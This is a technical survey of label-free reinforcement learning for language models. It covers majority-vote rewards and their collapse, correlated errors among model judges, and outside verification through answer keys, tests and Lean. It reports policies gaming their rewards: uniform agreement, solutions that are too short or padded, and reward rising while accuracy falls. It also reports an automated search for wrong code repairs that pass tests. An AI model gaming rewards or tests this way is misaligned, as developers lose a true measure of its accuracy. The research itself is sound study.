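Voting alone improves an answer without changing the policy, but *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote to train the policy. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, starts with a set of questions without answers. The policy writes 64 answers to each question, and the most frequent one becomes the label, so the policy serves as its own supervisor. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the policy on 32 of the 64 answers, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

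The best-known result comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the exam's questions, without the answers, raised its accuracy on those questions from 12.9% to 40.2%. Across several benchmarks, the trained model's individual answers were more accurate than the original model's votes over 64 answers. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the true answers.

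Qwen2.5-Math-7B is one of the Qwen models that Wu and colleagues found could complete MATH-500 problems from memory, so its MATH-500 result may partly reflect recall. Other model families improved less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME questions, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. On graduate-level science questions, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

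The AIME result is surprising because only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training. Even so, 92% of the rewards were correct, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to what they call a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should receive a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Suppose that, of ten answers to a question, one is correct, two share the same wrong result, and the other seven are wrong in seven different ways. The shared wrong result becomes the label, and the seven other wrong answers correctly receive 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right. The policy's wrong answers to the AIME questions were similarly scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its output.

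The 92% is only modest reassurance, because a supervisor that rejected every answer would be right about 87% of the time if the policy was right only 13% of the time. The 8% of rewards that were wrong all came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, since a correct label makes every reward for its question correct. About one reward in eight was wrong on those questions. There, every correct answer earns 0 and only wrong answers earn 1, which makes J negative. In the example with ten answers, GRPO gives each of the matching wrong answers a weight of +2, and gives the correct answer and the seven scattered mistakes −0.5 each. The update therefore favours the most common mistake even though 70% of the rewards are right.

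A majority-vote reward thus gives correct supervision on some questions and misleading supervision on the rest. Results across difficulty levels in MATH-500 suggest that the policy's starting ability matters a great deal. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the benchmark's five levels raised accuracy by 45.4 percentage points on the easiest problems and by 16.8 on the hardest.

### How agreement replaces correctness

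The majority-vote reward measures agreement, which a policy can increase without becoming more accurate. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a policy that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its answers all agree, so they all earn the full reward.

A policy can also drift towards false agreement one question at a time. In He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a theorem describes what happens when training rewards the majority answer and penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and *β* the strength of the penalty. If training ran to completion against a fixed label, the new probability would be

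*p*′ = *p*e^(1/*β*) / (*p*e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*). Real training takes only part of that step before the next vote, but each round still favours the leading answer. If the leader never changes and every update raises its probability, as the theorem assumes, the policy converges to its initial majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

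Suppose the leading wrong answer starts at 40% and the correct one at 35%, and each round doubles the leader's odds. After five rounds, the wrong answer has about 96% and the correct one less than 3%. The average reward rises throughout because more answers match the label each round.

To see whether this happens in practice, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true answers. At first, the majority-vote model matched or beat the other on three competition benchmarks. Then its reward kept rising while the rewards became less accurate and its benchmark scores fell. The team varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per question. Performance eventually declined under nearly all the settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps,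 or roughly four passes through the data.

Rewards based on the policy's confidence in its own words also degraded, but in different ways. When the team rewarded the total probability of a solution, the solutions became too short, because every additional word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per word, the policy padded its solutions with repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to correlated errors and exploitation.

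He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong.

Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe a period early in training when the policy still gives the correct answer sometimes, but less often than a wrong one. Once this period ends, further training can hardly ever undo the wrong majority. To detect this period, they track how often a question's majority label has changed over recent steps, which they call the flip rate. If a question's leading answers have been competing, a falling flip rate suggests that one of them is about to take over. Their system, TTRL-Guard,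 monitors each question and intervenes in training when it detects warning signs. However, the warning depends on competition between answers. If a wrong answer leads from the start, the label may never change, and the question then looks like one the policy has answered correctly all along.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to train on fewer questions. He et al. found that small datasets avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong, because training changed the policy only locally. They recommend majority-vote rewards for adapting a model to a small set of questions, as TTRL does. This approach gives up the prospect of learning from unlimited unlabelled data, and the model can avoid collapse and still answer those questions incorrectly.

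Other methods try to discount unreliable votes. Yu and colleagues' method, RESTRAIN, changes the majority-vote reward in three ways. It treats every answer the policy gives as a possible label and weights each by its share of the vote, so an answer with 35% still gets some credit when another has 40%. If even the leading answer has very few votes, RESTRAIN penalises all the answers to that question. It also gives less weight to questions on which the original policy was inconsistent, and fixes these weights before training so that growing agreement can't inflate them.

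Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 competition problems. Its average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks was 38.0 before training, 42.2 after training with TTRL, 51.0 with RESTRAIN and 51.4 with the true answers. On OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, a model derived from Llama, RESTRAIN reached 35.8, against 30.6 for TTRL and 39.6 for the true answers. These are large gains from unlabelled questions. But RESTRAIN's three changes all treat low agreement as the sign of an unreliable label, so a wrong answer with 90% of the vote passes every filter and receives nearly full weight.

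Several related methods have the same limit, although they use the policy's output in different ways:

- *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority label discards useful information about the other answers, and bases the reward on the whole distribution instead.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only when agreement meets strict criteria, and otherwise concentrates on identifying answers that are probably wrong.
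- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight votes by the policy's confidence at each step and hold separate votes within subgroups of answers.
- Zhang and colleagues examine the steps of each solution. They found that in correct solutions the intermediate steps tended to point to the final answer early and consistently, whereas in wrong ones they wavered for longer.

Each method extracts more information from the policy, and the last would detect some errors that a vote misses. None adds evidence from outside the policy, so a policy that reasons smoothly and consistently to a false conclusion can pass all of them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem, in which a popular false answer gains votes in every round, by checking the answers with an external tool.

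### Wrong votes that cancel out

Majority-vote training can do better than the policy's initial votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The theorem by He and colleagues treats each question separately. On that view, every question would settle on its initial majority answer, and the accuracy couldn't have changed.

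One proposed explanation is that training updates one set of parameters using many questions at once. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers, and the other questions accounted for the rest. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, but many wrong labels can do more if their errors push the parameters in the same direction.

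Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The useful signal points in the same direction across many questions, so it grows in proportion to their number. Going from 64 questions to 256 doubles the total error but quadruples the signal. In a large enough batch, the signal is larger than the error even if many labels are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and a larger batch doesn't make them smaller relative to it.

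The team tested this by calculating the updates that majority labels and true labels would each produce for the same answers. On five Qwen and Llama models, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, after the team corrected for the random choice of questions. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

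The pattern of errors in the rewards matters. Reversing up to 30% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but when the same share was reversed by a fixed rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer kept that direction. The finding agrees with an experiment by He and colleagues, who trained on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and saw the answers to two other problems change from wrong to correct.

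This is the strongest reply to the collapse argument, but it covers only part of training. The comparison leaves out questions on which the policy's answers were all correct or all wrong, because true labels produce no update there. These made up 92 of the 256 questions in the main model's first batch. Majority labels can still produce an update on such questions, and if every answer is wrong, the update can only favour a mistake. The comparison also covers only single steps from the same starting point. Over a whole run, the policy trained on true labels ended with more accurate majority answers on new questions than the policy trained on majority labels.

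Wilson and colleagues expect errors to stop cancelling out when a policy holds a widespread misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. This repetition could explain why majority-vote training looks sound early on but collapses later. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the errors aligned at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

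### Predicting which answer will win

The initial leader doesn't always win. He and colleagues assume a sample large enough for the leader to stay the same, but training often uses only eight or sixteen answers per question, and with two close answers the runner-up may win several early votes by chance. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how likely the runner-up is to take over for good. In their simplest model, where each answer has its own adjustable score,

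chance that the runner-up wins = P(*Y* > *g*/(*s*√*η*)),

where *Y* is a standard normal random variable, *g* the initial gap between the two scores, *η* the size of each training step and *s* the accumulated randomness of the votes. In a simulated question with ten options and groups of eight answers, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The formula implies that cutting the step size to a quarter would reduce this to about 15%, because smaller steps average out more of the random variation. That helps if the leader is correct. If the correct answer is the runner-up, larger and noisier steps give it a better chance.

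In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of an unpopular answer can also lower that of a leading answer the network treats as similar. An answer that starts slightly ahead can lose for this reason alone. The team measured these connections before training and used them to predict the winner on multiple-choice questions for three models, with better results than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. In the runs that the team continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 questions on which an answer had reached 95% probability changed its answer.

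A developer could use such predictions to find questions on which no answer is clearly ahead, then leave them out or obtain labels for them before training. The theory covers only answers that are a single token (the unit of text a model writes at one time), such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It doesn't yet apply to long solutions that can reach the same answer in many ways. It also doesn't indicate whether the winning answer is correct. When a wrong answer starts far ahead, the prediction is most confident, and the policy will almost certainly learn the mistake.

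## The case for combining several fallible checkers

A developer can combine verdicts from several checkers instead of relying on a policy's votes on its own answers, which all come from one model. No single checker has to be reliable, because the others will usually catch an error that one misses. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) starts from John von Neumann's question of how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. It proves that checkers which accept correct answers even slightly more often than wrong ones can bring the error rate as low as the developer likes, provided there are enough of them and their errors are independent.

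### Unanimity and majority

A developer can require every checker to accept an answer, or require only that more than half of them do. The table applies both rules to the running example of 700 correct and 300 wrong answers. Each checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and the checkers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
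|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 630 | 90 | 12.5% |
| All of three | 510 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Majority of three | 680 | 65 | 8.7% |
| All of nine | 271 | fewer than 0.01 | 0.002% |
| Majority of nine | 699 | 30 | 4.1% |

Requiring every checker to accept an answer removes far more errors than a majority vote, but it also rejects more correct answers with each checker added. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general rule that if one check accepts a correct answer with probability 0.9, *k* independent checks all accept it with probability 0.9^*k*. A majority vote rejects almost no correct answers but removes errors more slowly.

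Majority voting and unanimity also place different requirements on a checker. Majority voting relies on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes independent voters who are each right with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the chance of a wrong majority among *n* voters is at most e^(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Zhang and Martinez (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that a checker must clear this threshold separately on correct answers and on wrong ones. A lenient checker that accepts every correct answer and 95% of wrong ones is below the threshold on wrong answers, and a majority of nine such independent checkers would accept practically every wrong answer. Requiring all nine to accept would still remove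 37% of the wrong answers.

### How independent checks multiply the odds

As before, *q* is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, *a* the false accept rate and *b* the false reject rate. A check accepts a share *q*(1 − *b*) of all answers that are correct and a share (1 − *q*)*a* that are wrong. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

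odds after one check = *q*/(1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*)/*a*.

The check has multiplied the original odds by the ratio of true accepts to false accepts, which is the factor of 3 in the running example. If the next checker's errors are independent, the same step applies again, and after *k* unanimous checks the odds are

*q*/(1 − *q*) × ((1 − *b*)/*a*)^*k*.

Starting from odds of 7 to 3 that an answer is correct, six checks bring the share of wrong answers among those that pass every check below one in a thousand, and twelve bring it below one in a million. Even the lenient checker, with a ratio of only 1/0.95, would reach one in a thousand after 119 checks. More checks also reject more correct answers. In the running example, 53% of correct answers pass all six checks and 28% pass all twelve. A checker with a ratio of exactly 1 adds nothing, however often a developer applies it. If the ratio is below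 1, swapping the checker's verdicts would make it useful, but only someone with ground truth would know to do so.

The derivation uses the same *a* at every step, so it assumes that a wrong answer that has passed five checks is as likely to fail the sixth as an unchecked wrong answer is to fail its first.

### Errors that survive the early checks

That assumption fails when some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong answers have obvious errors, which pass each check 10% of the time, and the other 50 have subtle errors, which pass 50% of the time. The first check has an average false accept rate of 30%, leaving 5 answers with obvious errors and 25 with subtle ones. The second check accepts 43% of these on average. After five checks, about 1.6 wrong answers remain, compared with 0.24 if every error had passed each check 30% of the time. Early checks remove most of the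 obvious errors, so the wrong answers that reach later checks mostly have subtle ones.

Han's model, in which *a* varies from one wrong answer to another, expresses this as a formula. Let *m*ₖ be the average of *a*^*k* over all wrong answers, which is the chance that a wrong answer passes *k* checks. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*ₖ).

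When *a* is the same for every wrong answer, *m*ₖ equals *a*^*k* and the formula reduces to the independent case, but when *a* varies, *m*ₖ is larger than in the independent case from the second check onward.

Han works through a case where half of the policy's answers are correct, the average false accept rate is 30%, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The passing probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

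| Number of checks | Chance that a remaining wrong answer passes the latest check | Share wrong if errors are independent | Share wrong in the correlated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 62% | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 74% | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The two models match only for the first check. After five checks, the independent formula understates the errors by a factor of 20, and after ten, by a factor of about 3,000. One more check is enough to cut the remaining errors to a third if the checks are independent, but in the correlated model the same cut eventually requires doubling the number of checks.

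The outlook is worse if the checker never catches some errors at all. Suppose a share *u* of the wrong answers passes every time. As the number of checks grows, *m*ₖ falls towards *u* and stops there, so reliability can't rise above

*q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*u*).

If half of the answers are correct and 10% of the errors would pass every possible check, at most 10 in 11 accepted answers (90.9%) can be correct, however many checks the developer adds.

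Han tested this theory only on synthetic data, generated from the kind of distribution the model assumes. On 4,000 simulated answers, the method estimated the correlation well, giving 0.27 for a true value of 0.30 even with only two verdicts per wrong answer. The ceiling was much harder to estimate. Han compared a simulation in which 10% of errors always passed with one in which the same 10% passed 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none, but they looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer and could be told apart with fifty.

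Tests on real models suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is optimistic when a developer repeats a check with the same model. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, decide whether answers agreed with a reference solution. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts. On the main set of 150 answers, half of them correct, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. At 0.50, Han's formula gives an error rate of 9.6% after five checks instead of 4.7%.

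### When another check does harm

Checks also reject correct answers. This is why, in the running example, adding a second checker that accepted every wrong answer the supervisor accepted made the accepted answers slightly less reliable. With more checks like this, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 27% after ten checks and more than half after twenty.

Repeated checking can do harm even when every wrong answer has some chance of being caught. Han considers a checker that accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, with both rates varying from answer to answer. Half of the answers are correct at the start. Among the answers that remain, the correct share rises to 69% after one check and peaks at 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. The sixth check is the first to lower it, because by then the remaining correct answers pass 76% of the time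 and the remaining wrong ones 78%. The formula that assumes independent checks would have predicted steady improvement to nearly 100%. The effect of the next check depends on how often the checker accepts the correct and wrong answers that are left, and its average error rates on fresh answers don't show that.

Majority votes can do harm too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact condition. Let *T*ₖ be the share of correct answers that a majority of *k* verdicts accepts and *F*ₖ the share of wrong ones. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable than a single verdict whenever

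*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁.

A vote amplifies whatever most checkers believe, so if most of them accept a particular wrong answer, voting makes its acceptance more certain.

Iyengar checked this against the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, drawing a judge at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. The factor was larger for wrong answers, so the condition for harm held. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Reliability fell on 61% of the questions but barely changed on average.

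On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges gave the opposite result. Voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The average share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 57% to 64%. The voting rule alone doesn't show which result to expect on a new set of questions, so Iyengar recommends measuring the effect on a small labelled sample before collecting extra verdicts. When each verdict used as much of a fixed budget as writing another candidate answer, always taking nine verdicts was never the best use of that budget.

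### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey sampling expresses the loss from correlated errors as a number of votes. The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of 1/*n* times that of a single vote. If every pair of votes has a correlation *ρ*, the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times that of a single vote. The panel therefore carries as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

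independent votes, which can never exceed 1/*ρ*. By this measure, ten repeated verdicts from one of Zhang and Martinez's models were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Using different models as checkers helps less than their number suggests, because their errors can be correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer for each pair. Across 1,000 pairs, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96, and no number of similar judges could raise the total above about 2.6.

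The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, allowing for some pairs being harder than others, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if they erred independently. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

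Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a separate test with fixed answers, in which judges chose the better of two replies, it was worth 1.99.

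Kohli also found that the best single judge roughly matched the panel on the main test, with 71.8%, and beat it on three others by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires ground truth. Without it, a judge picked at random from the nine would average 67.5% on the main test, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel can also outperform all its members, as it did in *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label data for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated between configurations from the same model family than between those from different families (0.53 against 0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

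### Weighting checkers without ground truth

A simple majority vote counts good and poor checkers equally. If we knew their error rates, we could use the odds calculation to weight their votes correctly. In the running example, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 3, while a rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, because this checker rarely rejects a correct answer. One rejection should therefore count for more than one acceptance. However, the error rates are hard to find without an answer key.

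In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to rate doctors who had reviewed patient files when nobody knew the correct assessments, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) recounts in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*. The usual procedure first treats the majority verdict on each case as true and estimates each checker's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to reweight the votes and estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct. These probabilities replace the majority verdicts, and the procedure repeats until the estimates settle.

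The accuracy of independent checkers can be estimated from how often they agree, without knowing which answers are correct. Suppose three independent checkers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. For each checker, let *d* be twice its accuracy minus one. For each pair, doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one gives the product of the two checkers' *d* values, which is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 respectively. The first checker's *d* is then √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

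The calculation assumes that the checkers are mostly right and that their errors are independent given the ground truth. The verdicts alone can't confirm either assumption. For example, checkers that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same agreement rates as checkers that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel makes this limit precise by distinguishing consistency from soundness. Without an answer key, one can prove that a proposed set of grades contradicts the observed verdicts, but not that a consistent set is true. For a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are about 168 million ways to specify how many answers are "yes" and how many of each kind a checker got right. The checker's responses rule out all but about 250,000.

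Correlated errors make the method fail in practice. Zhang and Martinez applied a model of this type to repeated verdicts from 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. In all 42, its 95% interval for the false accept rate missed the value calculated from human labels, and it underestimated the sum of the two error rates, typically by 0.31. The model treats repeated verdicts as independent, so it overestimates the accuracy of a judge that gives the same wrong verdict ten times. Adding a parameter for the correlation raised the intervals' coverage to 90% on the main set. But where J was zero or negative, the improved model ranked wrong answers above correct ones, because it still assumes that J is positive.

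Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from the other things that influence several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. Their method analyzes how the judges' scores vary together and separates links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality, on the assumption that scores vary together mainly because the answers differ in quality. It then weights each judge according to how closely its scores follow that factor.

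The team combined 11 to 20 small models on 12 public benchmarks. CARE had the lowest error on all six that use numerical scores. Its largest reported gain was a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority voting on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot replies. Compared with a simple average of the scores, the reduction was about 9%. On the six benchmarks with binary or paired choices, a version of CARE was the most accurate on five. The Dawid–Skene method had inconsistent results on these six, raising accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5% in comparisons of summaries but lowering it from 70.1% to 55.1% on PKU-BETTER, a set of preferences between replies. CARE's two versions could also differ widely. On SHP, another preference set, one reached 69.5% and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote, and a developer without labels could not have known which was more accurate.

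Kohli is more pessimistic about weighting. The Dawid–Skene method and weighting by measured accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges, even though the accuracy weights used ground truth. Kohli did not test CARE, but the results are compatible, because CARE can improve on a majority vote and still do far worse than independent judges would. Iyengar's results suggest another risk, that merging scores can be less accurate than using a single judge. Weaver, which merges the scores of many weak verifiers, selected correct answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, where a single judge's verdict did better.

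All these methods learn from differences between checkers. If only half of the judges favour long answers, their disagreement reveals the bias. But when every judge favours long answers more strongly than good ones, length becomes the strongest shared factor, and CARE would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that is a danger. The problem is even clearer when every checker has learned the same false theorem, because a method that uses only their verdicts can't distinguish a proof that relies on the theorem from a sound one. The Dawid–Skene procedure would even count the acceptances as evidence that the checkers are accurate.

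Human labels on some of the answers solve only part of this problem. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where J was positive. The model got no better at identifying which unlabelled answers were wrong, because a label on one answer can't supply information missing from the verdicts on another.

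## The case for evidence from outside the model

A check is most useful when something other than a trained model's opinion decides the result. A panel of models that have all learned the same false theorem can't expose the mistake, but a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules can, because its verdict doesn't depend on anything learned from training text. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, asks for verification from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement".

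The argument relies on many answers being easier to check than to find. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on using AI output, describes certificates, which are pieces of evidence that confirm a solution with far less work than finding it took. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them, whichever model proposed them.

Outside checks are still sometimes wrong. A person or model has to write the answer key, the tests or the formal statement, and the check covers only what they wrote.

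### Answer keys

The simplest outside check compares the policy's final answer with an answer key. A program extracts the answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs of this kind on model answers from four sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000.

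When the programs checked answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. However, they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets. At the 99% and 86% rates, a program checking the running example would accept 602 of the 700 correct answers and about 6 of the 300 wrong ones, while the supervisor accepts 630 correct answers and 90 wrong ones.

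Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the key only in form. "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equal, but nobody can write a rule for every such pair. The programs did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. On general science questions, the programs accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured these errors without a judge. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection of these rewrites is a proven mistake. Other rewrites changed the answer by one to make it wrong.

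| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs that received a verdict | Answers wrong by one accepted, for keys of 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Exact, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different verdicts on about half of the answers. With the default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real answers don't contain these variations at the same rates, so the table doesn't estimate how often a checker rejects a policy's correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of about 226,000 real answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct.

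The 100% in the last column comes from the checker's relative tolerance of 0.01%. The checker treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000, but it never accepted an answer wrong by one when the key was below 10,000. The average false accept rate for answers wrong by one was 16%, which hides this pattern. Running the same check again would catch none of the wrong answers it accepted.

A language model can recover some of the correct answers that the program rejects. Huang and colleagues kept every answer the program accepted and had a small model compare each rejected answer with the key. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with this combination, compared with 55.0 when trained with the program alone. The reviewing model must be accurate, because most of the answers it sees are wrong. In the running example, the program rejects 98 correct answers and about 294 wrong ones.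 A reviewer with the supervisor's error rates would accept about 88 of the correct answers and about 88 of the wrong ones. The team's reviewer did much better, and over 98% of the answers the combination accepted were correct.

### Running the program

Developers can check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the required ones. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the tests cover only a few possible inputs, so a program can pass them and still be wrong. In 2023, Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80. According to Gupta and Joshi, the added tests lowered measured pass rates by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

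Newer audits show that tests can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, the Python benchmark used in several of the noise experiments, accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejects. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had rejected some correct ones.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair real software. Rajan's 2026 audit, also summarised by Gupta and Joshi, used an automated attacker to search for incorrect repairs that would pass a task's tests. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% when it had a single attempt. These figures count tasks with a gap in their tests, not the share of wrong repairs that pass, which could be much lower for a policy that isn't looking for gaps.

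The same benchmark also has flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI reported such tests in at least 59.4% of 138 problems from the benchmark. It had chosen problems that models often failed to solve, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

### Formal proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof in which every step follows from fixed rules. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks the steps and rejects an invalid proof, however persuasive it is. *Automation and Validation* points out that a false result could pass only if its proof happened to exploit an unknown bug, and that proving the wrong thing is a much more likely mistake. The essay describes collision-avoidance software with a formal proof of safety that assumed, among other things, that both aircraft flew at exactly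 constant speed.

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mismatches in about 10,000 problems from five sets of Lean problems and their later versions. Their automated checks produced 4,833 findings. Many are only warnings, and some repeat the same fault across versions of a set. But 398 come with a mechanical proof that something is wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of these, 199, are in ProverBench and involve statements assumed without proof, which a prover could cite instead of proving the theorem itself.

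Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives every subtraction and division an answer, so 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, and 2/0 is 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without looking any different. Other faults come from incomplete translation. For example, a problem may ask for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the formal version includes only the inequality. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

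Such faults can lower or raise a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 provably faulty problems, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, many faulty statements were too easy, and pass rates fell when the team used a corrected version. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

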